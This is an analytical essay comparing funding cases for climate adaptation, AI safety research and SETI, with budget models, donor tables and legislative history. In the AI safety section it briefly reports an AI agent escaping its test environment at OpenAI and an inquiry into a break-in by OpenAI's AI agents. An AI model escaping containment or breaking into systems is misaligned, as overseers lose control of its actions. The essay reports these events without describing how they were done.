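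The article gives the fall once in dollars, as above, and once in pounds, from £42 billion to £11.8 billion. The pound signs are almost certainly mistakes, because the underlying list converts every pledge to dollars. The article's figure for money that governments gave directly in 2024, "£43.9bn", also makes more sense in dollars. Gabbatiss describes such spending as roughly a third of climate finance for developing countries, and $43.9 billion is 32% of the OECD's total for that year, while £43.9 billion would be about 41%.

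The new total counts countries that have announced nothing as zero. Only five countries have made new multi-year pledges, and Britain, which is halving its climate finance, is the only large donor among them. Germany, France and Japan have not yet set out their plans but are unlikely to spend nothing, so actual spending will probably fall by much less than 70%. Developed countries must send the UN their projected spending by the end of 2026, which should provide a better guide.

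However, some of the decline has already reached actual budgets. Total foreign aid, from which much of this money comes, fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest one-year drop on record. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) attributes 70% of the drop to the United States and expects a further fall of 6.9% in 2026. Germany missed its €6 billion target in 2025, according to Eckstein's *Multilateral climate funds* (2026).

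The experts Gabbatiss consulted blame war, strained public finances and the rise of the far right. They do not list AI investment as a cause. Dawn describes the same pressures in Europe, where governments are trying to rearm while facing American tariffs. Abraham and colleagues also cite higher interest rates, which make it more expensive for governments to lend on easy terms.

### Who earns the return

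Private investors put more than three hundred times as much into cutting emissions as into adaptation, because they can keep more of the returns. The owner of a solar farm, for example, may earn nothing for the benefit to the climate, which everyone shares, but can repay the bank by selling electricity.

Suppose a flood wall costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of damage to a town. The builder cannot charge the households behind the wall, because it protects those who refuse to pay just as well as those who pay. An investor who cares only about profit will therefore turn down the wall and choose a solar farm that returns $11 million for the same $10 million. Only a government, which can tax the whole town, has a good reason to build the wall.

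The exceptions support this explanation. Of the $3.8 billion in private money spent on adaptation in 2024, about $2.9 billion went to water projects, mostly desalination plants, whose owners sell the water. Cutting emissions from farms and forests is not adaptation, but it also attracts little private money. It benefits scattered groups of people and often has no reliable income. Farming, forestry and fisheries together received $8 billion for cutting emissions in 2024. The Climate Policy Initiative estimates that land use needs about 150 times what it gets.

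High interest rates and the high returns that shareholders demand can also more than double the cost of an adaptation project in poor countries. Guarantees from public lenders can help. Abraham and colleagues argue that investors dismiss adaptation too quickly. They cite a programme that has backed about twenty ways of financing adaptation over the last decade, which have since raised more than $650 million from private investors. That shows some projects can pay, but at that rate private money will not fill a gap of more than $270 billion a year.

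### Is climate work neglected?

Supporters of long-shot science can fairly object that climate change is one of the best-funded causes in the world. International public funders give about $30 billion a year for climate adaptation alone. That is at least several hundred times what SETI gets and more than twice what the Manhattan Project spent in its peak year, in today's money. If additional money does the most good in causes that have received little, it should go to something other than climate change.

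However, funders could not have given most of the $2 trillion to another cause. Households spent $333 billion of it on things like electric cars, heat pumps and rooftop panels, and banks and companies invested another $900 billion or so because they expected a profit. The comparison with long-shot science should cover only the public and charitable money that funders allocate. The part of that money going to adaptation in poor countries is small compared with the need, and the four largest builders of data centres plan to spend the same amount every fifteen days in 2026.

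UNEP's $305 billion figure is an estimate of what adapting would cost, however, and does not show that each additional dollar would prevent more than a dollar of damage. Some projects on the list must be poor value. The advocates' case is strongest for cheap measures such as storm warnings, yet international funding for disaster preparation in the least developed countries fell by 57% in 2024.

Some of the missing money could also come from within climate budgets. About 80% of the public money for cutting emissions from energy in 2024 went to wind and solar power, which Abraham and colleagues consider commercially viable. They want public funders to move towards power grids and other work that private investors avoid. But most of this money comes from rich countries and China and is spent at home, so redirecting it to Bangladesh or Mozambique would take the same political will as a new pledge.

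### Would the money save more lives elsewhere?

Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder and one of the largest donors to global health, raised a different objection in October 2025. In his memo *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, he accepted that climate change will do serious harm, especially in the poorest countries, but said it will not end civilisation. He wanted governments to judge their efforts more by how much they improve people's lives than by their effect on temperature. He argued that health and prosperity are the best protection against a hotter climate, and cited research suggesting that economic growth in poor countries would cut projected deaths from climate change by more than half. He still wanted to cut emissions, mainly by inventing clean products as cheap as the polluting ones. He told reporters he would accept another 0.1°C of warming to eradicate malaria.

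No funder faces that trade-off. By the formula above, 0.1°C corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or five and a half years of global emissions. Avoiding those emissions at $100 a tonne would cost $22 trillion, while published estimates for eradicating malaria are closer to $100 billion.

Comparing what an additional dollar achieves supports Gates's point better than his own example does. The economist Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. Cutting emissions at $100 a tonne would therefore cost about $440,000 for each life saved. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life with mosquito nets costs roughly $5,000. To match that, emission cuts would have to cost little more than $1 a tonne.

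Bressler counted only deaths from changes in temperature, and only up to 2100, so including later deaths and those from floods, hunger and war would raise the toll. Cleaner air saves lives too. Even if these effects made the true benefit ten times as large, the nets would still save more lives per dollar than cutting emissions at $100 a tonne. Some climate spending is far cheaper per tonne, however. Early subsidies for solar power helped lower its price for later buyers worldwide, and a campaign that wins a good law may avoid many tonnes per dollar. Nobody can predict such successes reliably, so the nets are the better choice for a donor who wants to be fairly sure of saving a life.

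Several climate scientists rejected how Gates had framed the choice. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania replied that Gates had it backwards and that nothing threatens developing countries more than the climate crisis. Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University objected to treating climate change as one more bucket to fill with money. She called it the hole in every bucket, because drought, heat and floods undo work on hunger, disease and clean water.

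Hayhoe is right about how the damage spreads, and her argument is a good reason for someone to cut emissions. But it does not help a health ministry decide how to spend $1 million this year, because mosquito nets also work in a warmer country and that sum would not change the temperature. Mann's claim may prove true over a century or more, but how much that should count today depends partly on how one discounts future harm.

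The choice Gates describes arises most clearly in foreign-aid budgets, which pay for both clinics and climate projects and are now shrinking. His argument is a reason not to spend scarce grants on cutting emissions in countries that emit little. It is a much weaker argument against adaptation, since the WHO lists early heatwave warnings and flood-resistant water supplies as health measures, and Gates himself wants more help for farmers facing worse weather. A funder persuaded by him would move money from wind turbines to vaccines and hardier crops, not to strong AI.

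## The case for paying for safety before capability

Some funders decline to help build strong AI because they accept that it could matter more than anything else they might fund. They expect companies to build it with or without public money, and another billion from a donor or a legislature would hardly speed this up, given how much those companies already spend. The same billion would have nearly tripled what donors gave for AI safety in 2025.

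The largest of these donors is the foundation Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Its staff wrote in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that many researchers now expected human-level AI within a decade. They wanted to prepare for systems that might pursue goals nobody had given them and harm people in the process.

Companies pay for some safety work themselves, because customers will not rent a model that deletes their files. They have much less reason to pay for protection against an unlikely catastrophe. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so the programme would be worth about $3.4 billion to the 340 million people of the United States. To a company worth $1 trillion, removing a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything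 is worth only $1 million. Counting the lives of 10,000 employees would add $100,000, so a board that thinks only of the company would turn the programme down.

Competition between AI companies makes this worse. The Stanford economist Charles Jones described the race to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company expects the others to race whatever it does and decides it may as well race too. Jones suggested taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety research.

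### How Jones works out a budget

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. He values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He counts only people alive today. For comparison, the United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP to the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly because people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones does not put much weight on the comparison, since nobody showed that 4% was the right amount.

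The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and money can probably remove only part of it. Jones writes the risk that remains after spending an amount x as:

remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1% in his central case. The share of that risk that spending could ever remove is φ, which he sets at half. The parameter α describes how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones chooses it so that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Spending a second year's GDP would remove half of the remainder, so returns diminish. The spending lasts ten years, and the danger comes once, at the end of that period.

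People should keep spending until the last dollar of consumption they give up is worth just as much as the lives it can be expected to save. Jones rearranges this condition into a rule of thumb:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP to spend, δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is about 180 years of consumption. Jones regards 0.01 as a cautious guess for η. If the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

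The full model gives much larger shares:

| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
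| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Counting a future generation changes the result the most. Among the assumptions about people now alive, the one that money can remove only a fifth of the risk lowers the result the most. In one row, more effective spending lowers the best budget because less money is then needed to achieve most of the reduction in risk.

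Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk between zero and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1% of GDP, which for the US is more than $310 billion a year. In 33% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

### Why the percentages look too high

These results conflict with the $100,000 that Jones starts from. At $10 million a life, $100,000 per person would be a fair price for removing the entire 1% risk. Spread over ten years, it comes to $10,000 a year, or about 12% of GDP per person. In the central case, however, Americans would pay 15.8% of GDP a year, or about $134,000 each over the decade, to cut the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. At the same value per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person.

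The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures income over ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption, which gives lives about ten times too much weight relative to spending. If both are measured in years and everything else is unchanged, the best budget in the central case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best share is about 8% of GDP. A rough calculation suggests that, with this correction, spending anything would be worthwhile in only about one in six of the random runs.

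A risk of 5% is not outlandish. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But those questions covered a period much longer than ten years, so the answers cannot be used in his model without adjustment.

Jones's rule of thumb holds up better after the correction. Its 1.8% becomes 0.18%, or about $55 billion a year, still about thirty times what donors expect to give in 2026. The two methods disagree because they make very different assumptions about small budgets. Raising spending from $1 billion to $2 billion a year for the decade would lower the risk by about one in 14,000 under the rule of thumb, but by only about one in 900,000 under the model's curve. To be worth the extra $10 billion to Americans alone, the increase would have to lower the risk by at least one in 340,000.

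Funders usually pick the most promising projects first, so the early billions probably do more good than the curve implies. Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". He may well be right, but his model does not establish it, because the right number depends on how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk, and nobody has measured that.

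### What donors, governments and companies spend

In the mid-2010s the AI safety field spent about $9 million a year, according to the blog post *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP*. About $5 million went to technical research, shared among 24 projects with a median budget of $100,000. The rest paid for other work, including recruitment and essays.

Growth since then has been uneven. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety rose from about $1 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017, but $30 million of that was a single grant to OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. They peaked at $82 million in 2021 and were down to about $28 million in 2024. Donors' plans for 2026 are on another scale:

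| Donor | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | guess, from a $1 billion budget for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | its own plan |
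| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | middle of its planned range |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | estimate |
| Five smaller funds | about $20 million | about $40 million | mostly estimates |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion | includes some double counting |

Some of these donors fund others, so some money is counted twice. Coefficient Giving, for example, supports BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funds, which makes its own grants. The double counting probably changes the totals very little. A bigger problem is that much of the money goes to policy groups, training courses and campaigns, so the totals overstate spending on safety research.

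Governments began funding AI safety work in 2023. Britain has committed about $159 million to its AI Security Institute and related research, and $74 million to a safety programme at ARIA, its agency for ambitious science. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union have together added about $106 million. All these sums cover several years, so governments spend much less per year than donors now do. Investors have also put about $268 million into companies that sell AI security and safety tools.

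The largest unknown is how much companies themselves spend on safety, because none of the leading developers publishes a figure. If together they spend $40 billion a year on research, each 1% that goes to safety is worth $400 million, as much as Coefficient Giving gave in 2025. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team within a year. Some safety costs would not appear in a research budget. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and that the company described the competitive cost as real.

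*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an online summary of Jones's paper, put the shortfall at over a thousandfold (an "OOM", or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). That figure compares Jones's uncorrected percentages with the smaller budgets of 2025. With the corrected rule of thumb and donors' plans for 2026, the shortfall is about thirtyfold, and counting company spending would reduce it further.

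### Can the field use more money?

About 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety in early 2026, by one extrapolation from earlier counts. Dividing $310 billion among them would give each over $220 million. Even the present sums are hard to spend well. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of staff had held the foundation back. Favaloro added that when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised to find so few excellent projects ready for funding.

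By 2026 Coefficient Giving mainly blamed a shortage of grantmakers. The post *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* put their number at perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026) expected each new hire at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

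Readers were sceptical. The blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two and moves millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or the fund is doing harm and should stop. In reply, lukeprog said that a good organisation may still have a funding gap because it wants a variety of donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient Giving's standard, or because nobody has had time to review it again. Much of the work is also finding founders for organisations that do not exist yet, which takes far longer than judging an application.

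Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, divided the 1,400 workers by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker, which does not look like a shortage of grantmakers. He suggested that some grantmakers do research instead. A Coefficient Giving employee answered that 1,400 was too low and that the better comparison was with everyone who could work on safety if somebody paid them.

The applicants' complaints are harder to answer. Several commenters described organisations that plead for talent and then reject almost everyone who applies. This is most likely because the field is shorter of experienced managers than of bright graduates. lukeprog conceded that the foundation could take on only so many beginners before it needed more people to supervise them. Managers take years to train, so a sudden tenfold increase in donations would probably fund a lot of weak projects. Computing power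 is easier to buy. A small team testing large models can spend millions on chips without hiring anyone, though it still needs a good experiment to run.

### Donors with a stake in AI

Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, equal to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026) explains in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. It covers giving to all causes, so safety would get part of the money.

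A fall in AI share prices would therefore cut the money for watching AI companies. A similar loss of funding followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its charitable fund had paid out about $19 million for AI safety that year, and some recipients had to return their grants. A crash in AI shares would also slow the building of more powerful models, so safety research might become less urgent while money was short. But some researchers who lost their jobs would not return for the next boom.

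Donors who own AI shares may also be too lenient with AI companies. Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That foundation's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. The arrangement does not show that anyone softened a finding. It is better than having OpenAI pay for the whole inquiry, but a government inspector would have fewer ties to the industry.

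Jaan Tallinn's giving is some evidence against the suspicion. He pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and invested early in Anthropic, yet his priorities include speed limits on AI, stricter liability laws and off-switches, all of which could make his shares worth less.

Other critics think the donors have too much influence over politicians. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes about fear of AI, argued in October 2026 that what looks like a broad movement is an organised lobby. She has a point about the money, since a few donors paid for most of the field until 2023, but that is little evidence about whether the danger is real. Rich foundations also pay for much of the campaigning on climate change, and researchers can still check the temperature record. Evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened is much harder to check, so the source of the money matters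 more for AI than for climate.

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that debating whether AI will destroy or save the world leaves out data centres and military uses of AI while technology executives get rich. Defenders of safety spending can reply that some of the research addresses present harms as well as future risks. For example, a method for checking whether a model follows instructions is useful today, although it would not help people who live next to a data centre.

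### Safety work that also advances capability

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, one of the field's largest grants at the time. OpenAI later released ChatGPT and started the present race, and one of lukeprog's commenters called the grant fairly terrible in hindsight. Its defenders could say that it gave Open Philanthropy early influence over the company, but it is hard to tell from outside how much that influence achieved.

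Research can have the same effect as grants. In 2017 a group that included safety researchers showed how to train an AI system from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The method grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. It also made the models pleasant enough to sell, and developers widely adopted it. The number of papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025.

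A donor can reduce this problem by avoiding work that companies would pay for anyway. Tests for dangerous abilities, or ways of catching a model that is trying to deceive its users, add little to a product. Such work can still contribute to capability, because a company that can catch deception may feel safe building something more powerful. For this reason, some people in the field would rather slow the development of more powerful models.

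### Limits on capability itself

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, its president, added to the calls for limits on AI. They wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than lose human control over the future. They proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the plan would pace the work rather than stop it.

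The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each word (strictly, each fragment of a word), the model assigns a probability to what actually comes next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next word)
perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. He also published the company's own scores, which gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed perplexity as one good measure among several. He quoted a researcher who preferred it to a limit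 on computing power because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before the second stage of training, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Developers could also game it easily, and a limit on the first stage would push them to put more effort into the second.

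The first drawback appears to be large. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared downloadable models with equal perplexity and found that their scores on a general index of ability still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most, and perhaps by less, since developers who could no longer improve the first stage would work harder on everything else.

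If a company could not build its next model without demonstrating safeguards, it would have a commercial reason to pay for the research behind them, and donors could concentrate on whatever it left out. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, is therefore too harsh in dismissing OpenAI's plan as a fancy way of setting no limits at all. But Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Until someone settles those points, a company that skips the research can still build the model.

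## The case for a small, steady budget for long shots, as argued for SETI

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed using radio telescopes to look for signals from other civilisations. They could not estimate the odds of success, but wrote that "if we never search the chance of success is zero". Morrison later called the proposal "unorthodox and improbable". Bernard Lovell, who ran the big radio telescope at Jodrell Bank in England, was intensely sceptical, though he later regretted his indifference.

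Supporters of SETI have extended that remark to research budgets in general. They think a society should set aside a small share of its research money for projects with a tiny or unknown chance of a very large discovery. They also think these projects should not have to compete for that money each year with projects whose researchers can promise results. The astronomer Jason Wright makes a minimal version of this claim in Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*, writing that SETI's best share of NASA's research money "is not zero".

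The argument that the chance of success is zero without a search is not enough on its own, because it applies equally to looking for Atlantis. SETI's supporters have better reasons for choosing SETI. Natural radio sources mostly spread their energy over many frequencies, so a signal in a very narrow band would be hard to attribute to nature. Telescopes that could detect one already exist and are cheap to use. These reasons support a modest budget. The biologist Zen Faulks, quoted in NASA's *Archaeology Anthropology and Interstellar Communication* (2015), thought the "incredible improbability" of alien intelligence should limit the effort spent on the search, but he didn't want it to stop.

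The astronomer Jill Tarter, who led much of NASA's search, said in Nextgov's *Congress Is Quietly Nudging NASA to Look for Aliens* (2018) that $10 million for a single year would not do much, but that the same sum every year would let people build special instruments and use them for a long time. NASA received $24.4 billion for fiscal 2026, according to The Planetary Society's *Save NASA Science 2025*, so $10 million a year would be about 0.04% of its budget.

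### Why nobody can state the odds

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake set out what one would need to know to predict N, the number of civilisations in the galaxy that people on Earth could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the number of suitable stars that form each year, fp is the share of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each of those. The next three factors are the shares of such planets on which life begins, intelligence evolves and somebody builds detectable technology. L is how many years a civilisation stays detectable. Drake estimated that there were about 10,000 detectable civilisations. The scientists he met that year at Green Bank, West Virginia, concluded that the number might be below a thousand or as high as a billion. Astronomers have since learned that planets are common, but Earth is still their only example for estimating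 the last four factors.

The galaxy has about 200 billion stars. If a billion civilisations were sending strong signals our way, about one star in 200 would host one, and a search of 800 stars should find several. If there were 10,000, as Drake estimated, the same search would have about one chance in 25,000 of finding any. Project Phoenix, a privately funded search, observed roughly 800 stars between 1995 and 2004 and found no signals. That is evidence against a billion civilisations, at least if they transmit in ways the telescopes could detect, but it has almost no bearing on Drake's estimate.

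The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued that SETI had practically no chance of success, because only one of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth developed technology. Carl Sagan, the astronomer and writer, replied that such reasoning could not replace a search. Sagan had the better argument, since one planet is weak evidence about the rest, but Mayr's doubts are still a good reason to keep the budget small. The astronomer Robert Rood shared Mayr's doubts but accepted Sagan's case for looking. He and a colleague put the chance of other intelligent life in the galaxy at 3%, and he later joined the search.

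### From Ozma to the Senate floor

| Years | Who paid | Dollars at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1981 | NASA | $0.1 million to $1.9 million a year |
| 1982 | NASA | nothing |
| 1983–1989 | NASA | $1.5 million to $2.4 million a year |
| 1990 | NASA | $4.2 million |
| 1991–1993 | NASA | $11.5 million to $12.3 million a year |
| From 1994 | Donors, for Project Phoenix | about $3 million a year needed |
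| 2001–2007 | Paul Allen and others, for the Allen Telescope Array | about $50 million to build |
| 2015–2025 | Yuri Milner, for Breakthrough Listen | up to $10 million a year pledged |

The first search, Drake's Project Ozma, listened to two nearby stars over two months in 1960 with a telescope at Green Bank. It cost very little, and its one exciting signal came from a secret military radar.

A far more ambitious NASA study in 1971, Project Cyclops, proposed linking a thousand antennas, each 100 metres across, for $6 billion to $10 billion. Its designers meant to build the array in stages and search after each one, so a few million dollars might have been enough. But people saw the drawing and price of the full array and took the plan as all or nothing. SETI received no money for several years, until NASA found $140,000 for a study in 1974.

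For fiscal 1979, NASA asked Congress for $2 million to begin a seven-year search. In February 1978, Senator William Proxmire gave the plan his "Golden Fleece" award for wasteful spending. He accused NASA of trying to exploit public enthusiasm for *Star Wars* and *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, according to CAFE's *We Have Looked in the Haystack Very Little*. Congress refused the money, and many people blamed the award.

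Smith (1980), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, disagrees in *Confronting Political Realities*. Proxmire had given NASA the same award for a building to store Moon rocks, and Congress paid for it anyway. Smith thinks NASA exposed SETI too early by listing it separately in the budget, before the project had a supporting study from the National Academy of Sciences or many scientists willing to lobby. Congress did not always look closely, and the House committee cut only $1.4 million of the $2 million because its staff could not find the rest in NASA's three-volume request.

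NASA then carried on less visibly, with money for "exobiology", the study of possible life elsewhere. Reason's *NASA Flimflams Congress* describes how the writer Robert Sheaffer used freedom-of-information requests to obtain a plan for spending $50.9 million on SETI over ten years. An official who had told the magazine there was "no SETI project" appeared in the plan as the SETI programme scientist. Sheaffer did not assess the science but objected that NASA was doing what Congress had refused to fund. The objection is fair, and it also applies to a protected share. If legislators have not agreed to protect the money, an agency can do so only by hiding it, and that protection lasts only until someone discovers the spending.

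In the autumn of 1981 Proxmire won an amendment that removed all SETI funding for 1982. Sagan then met him and persuaded him that the science was sound. Proxmire did not oppose SETI again, and the funding returned in 1983.

After years of design work, NASA began its full search on 12 October 1992, with a ten-year plan costing about $100 million. A telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico listened to selected nearby stars, while an antenna in California swept the sky with less sensitivity. On 22 September 1993, Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada proposed a last-minute amendment to end the programme. The Senate agreed, and Congress left $1 million to close it down.

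NASA's book gives two totals for the agency's whole SETI effort. John Billingham, who ran it, remembered just under $78 million, while the agency's yearly figures add up to $57 million. Billingham may have counted money from other NASA offices, such as the one that ran the antennas. NASA spent more than either total on Apollo in ten days of 1966, even before adjusting for inflation.

### Why so cheap a programme was easy to cancel

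Congressional staff told Veggeberg, in *NASA Search For Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future*, that politicians lost nothing by mocking SETI and got into the newspapers by doing it. In 1990 Representative Silvio Conte said that anyone who wanted evidence of aliens could buy a tabloid for 75 cents. In *Feds Reluctant to Fund ET Search, Says 'Contact' Scientist in New Book*, Scoles recounts that Bryan issued a press release, on paper made to look like the SETI Institute's, complaining that millions of dollars had not produced "a single little green fellow".

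Still, jokes had not been enough to end the programme before. Three congressional committees had tried to cancel it shortly before the search began, but a Senate subcommittee saved it with help from Senator Jake Garn, who had flown on the Space Shuttle. Garn had left the Senate by the time Bryan acted, and Bryan, unlike Proxmire, refused to meet the scientists. The programme was so small that the opinion of one or two senators could decide whether it survived.

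SETI also had few people with a financial reason to defend it. The researchers built much of their own equipment, so no large aerospace company stood to lose a contract. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute said in *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Cosmos* (Los Angeles Times) that closing SETI did not put many people out of work in any powerful politician's district. Biologists thought of it as astronomy, and many radio astronomers saw it as a competitor for their own funds.

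Contracts and jobs do not always save a project, however. In the same year, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas expected to cost almost $11 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics. Members wanted to show they were serious about the deficit. SETI's $12 million was about a twenty-thousandth of that year's federal deficit, but its ten-year cost of $100 million sounded large.

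The scientists could not promise a date for a result either. Tarter remarked that they had to ask for more money on the basis of previous "failures". Even John Gibbons, President Clinton's science adviser, said in 1994 that somebody would probably have picked up a signal by then if there were anything obvious out there. But according to Shostak, NASA had made less than a thousandth of its planned observations.

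NASA was in no position to fight because it had only just saved its space station and the Hubble Space Telescope was in orbit with a faulty mirror. Afterwards, Tarter told Nextgov, Bryan made it clear that asking for SETI again "wouldn't be good for the NASA budget". Officials stopped using the word "SETI". Congress had passed no lasting ban, but Pete Worden, a former head of NASA's Ames Research Center, said that a proposal whose main purpose was SETI was not going to get funded (Davis, 2018, *The search for extraterrestrial intelligence is getting a signal boost*). The National Science Foundation explicitly excluded SETI from a call for proposals in 1993, Tarter recalled in Science News' *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter*.

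Congress was cutting spending in 1993 because of the deficit, and it picked SETI partly because the program was ridiculed. Neither reason explains SETI's exclusion over the next twenty-five years, when the deficit briefly became a surplus and NASA spent heavily on looking for microbes. NASA's fear of angering Congress probably did more to keep SETI out than the original vote did.

### What the stop cost

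About 140 people worked on SETI at two NASA centres around 1990. The Independent's *Message to ET* reported NASA's estimate that ending the programme would put some 50 scientists out of a job. Several of them moved to the SETI Institute, a non-profit that had been a NASA contractor. NASA lent the institute the equipment, but the survey of the whole sky ended.

The loss of newcomers may have been greater. Wright describes a field with only a handful of practitioners left and almost no way to train more. Drake explained the problem in The Space Review's *A funding breakthrough for SETI*: "You don't get pay raises when you don't produce results." He advised astronomers to mix SETI with ordinary research, which protects their careers but leaves even committed researchers spending much of their time on other work.

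Unsteady funding left the Allen Telescope Array in California idle for more than seven months. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen gave $25 million towards the array, and the SETI Institute raised another $25 million. This paid for 42 of the 350 planned dishes, which began work in 2007. Running them cost about $1.5 million a year, or 3% of the $50 million raised to build them, and research cost another $1 million. The array shut down in April 2011, after the National Science Foundation cut its support by 90% and California also made cuts. It reopened in December with $200,000 from the public and a contract with the US Air Force.

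The delay did less harm to the search itself than people feared. The NASA scientist John Rummel warned in 1993 that a later restart would be impossible because commercial microwave signals would drown out faint ones from space. But the searchers of 2015 planned to cover at least five times as many frequencies as before, with five to ten times the sensitivity. Critics had long suggested waiting until computing became cheaper. Barney Oliver, one of the programme's leaders, replied that "Columbus didn't wait for jets". The critics were largely right about the equipment, but the delay also meant that a generation of people never learned to use it, and better receivers do not make up for that loss.

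### Living on donations

Oliver raised $7.5 million from wealthy Californians to continue the search of nearby stars as Project Phoenix. According to Reason's *E.T., Phone Earth*, the project then needed about $3 million a year, a quarter of what NASA had been spending.

Yuri Milner pledged a much larger sum, $100 million, in 2015. His project, Breakthrough Listen, rented about a fifth of the time on the Green Bank telescope for $2 million a year, and a quarter of the time on the Parkes telescope in Australia. Drake welcomed the prospect of planning from one year to the next after decades of being "poverty stricken". But Wright noted a few years later that spending was running far below the pledge and went to a few mature techniques.

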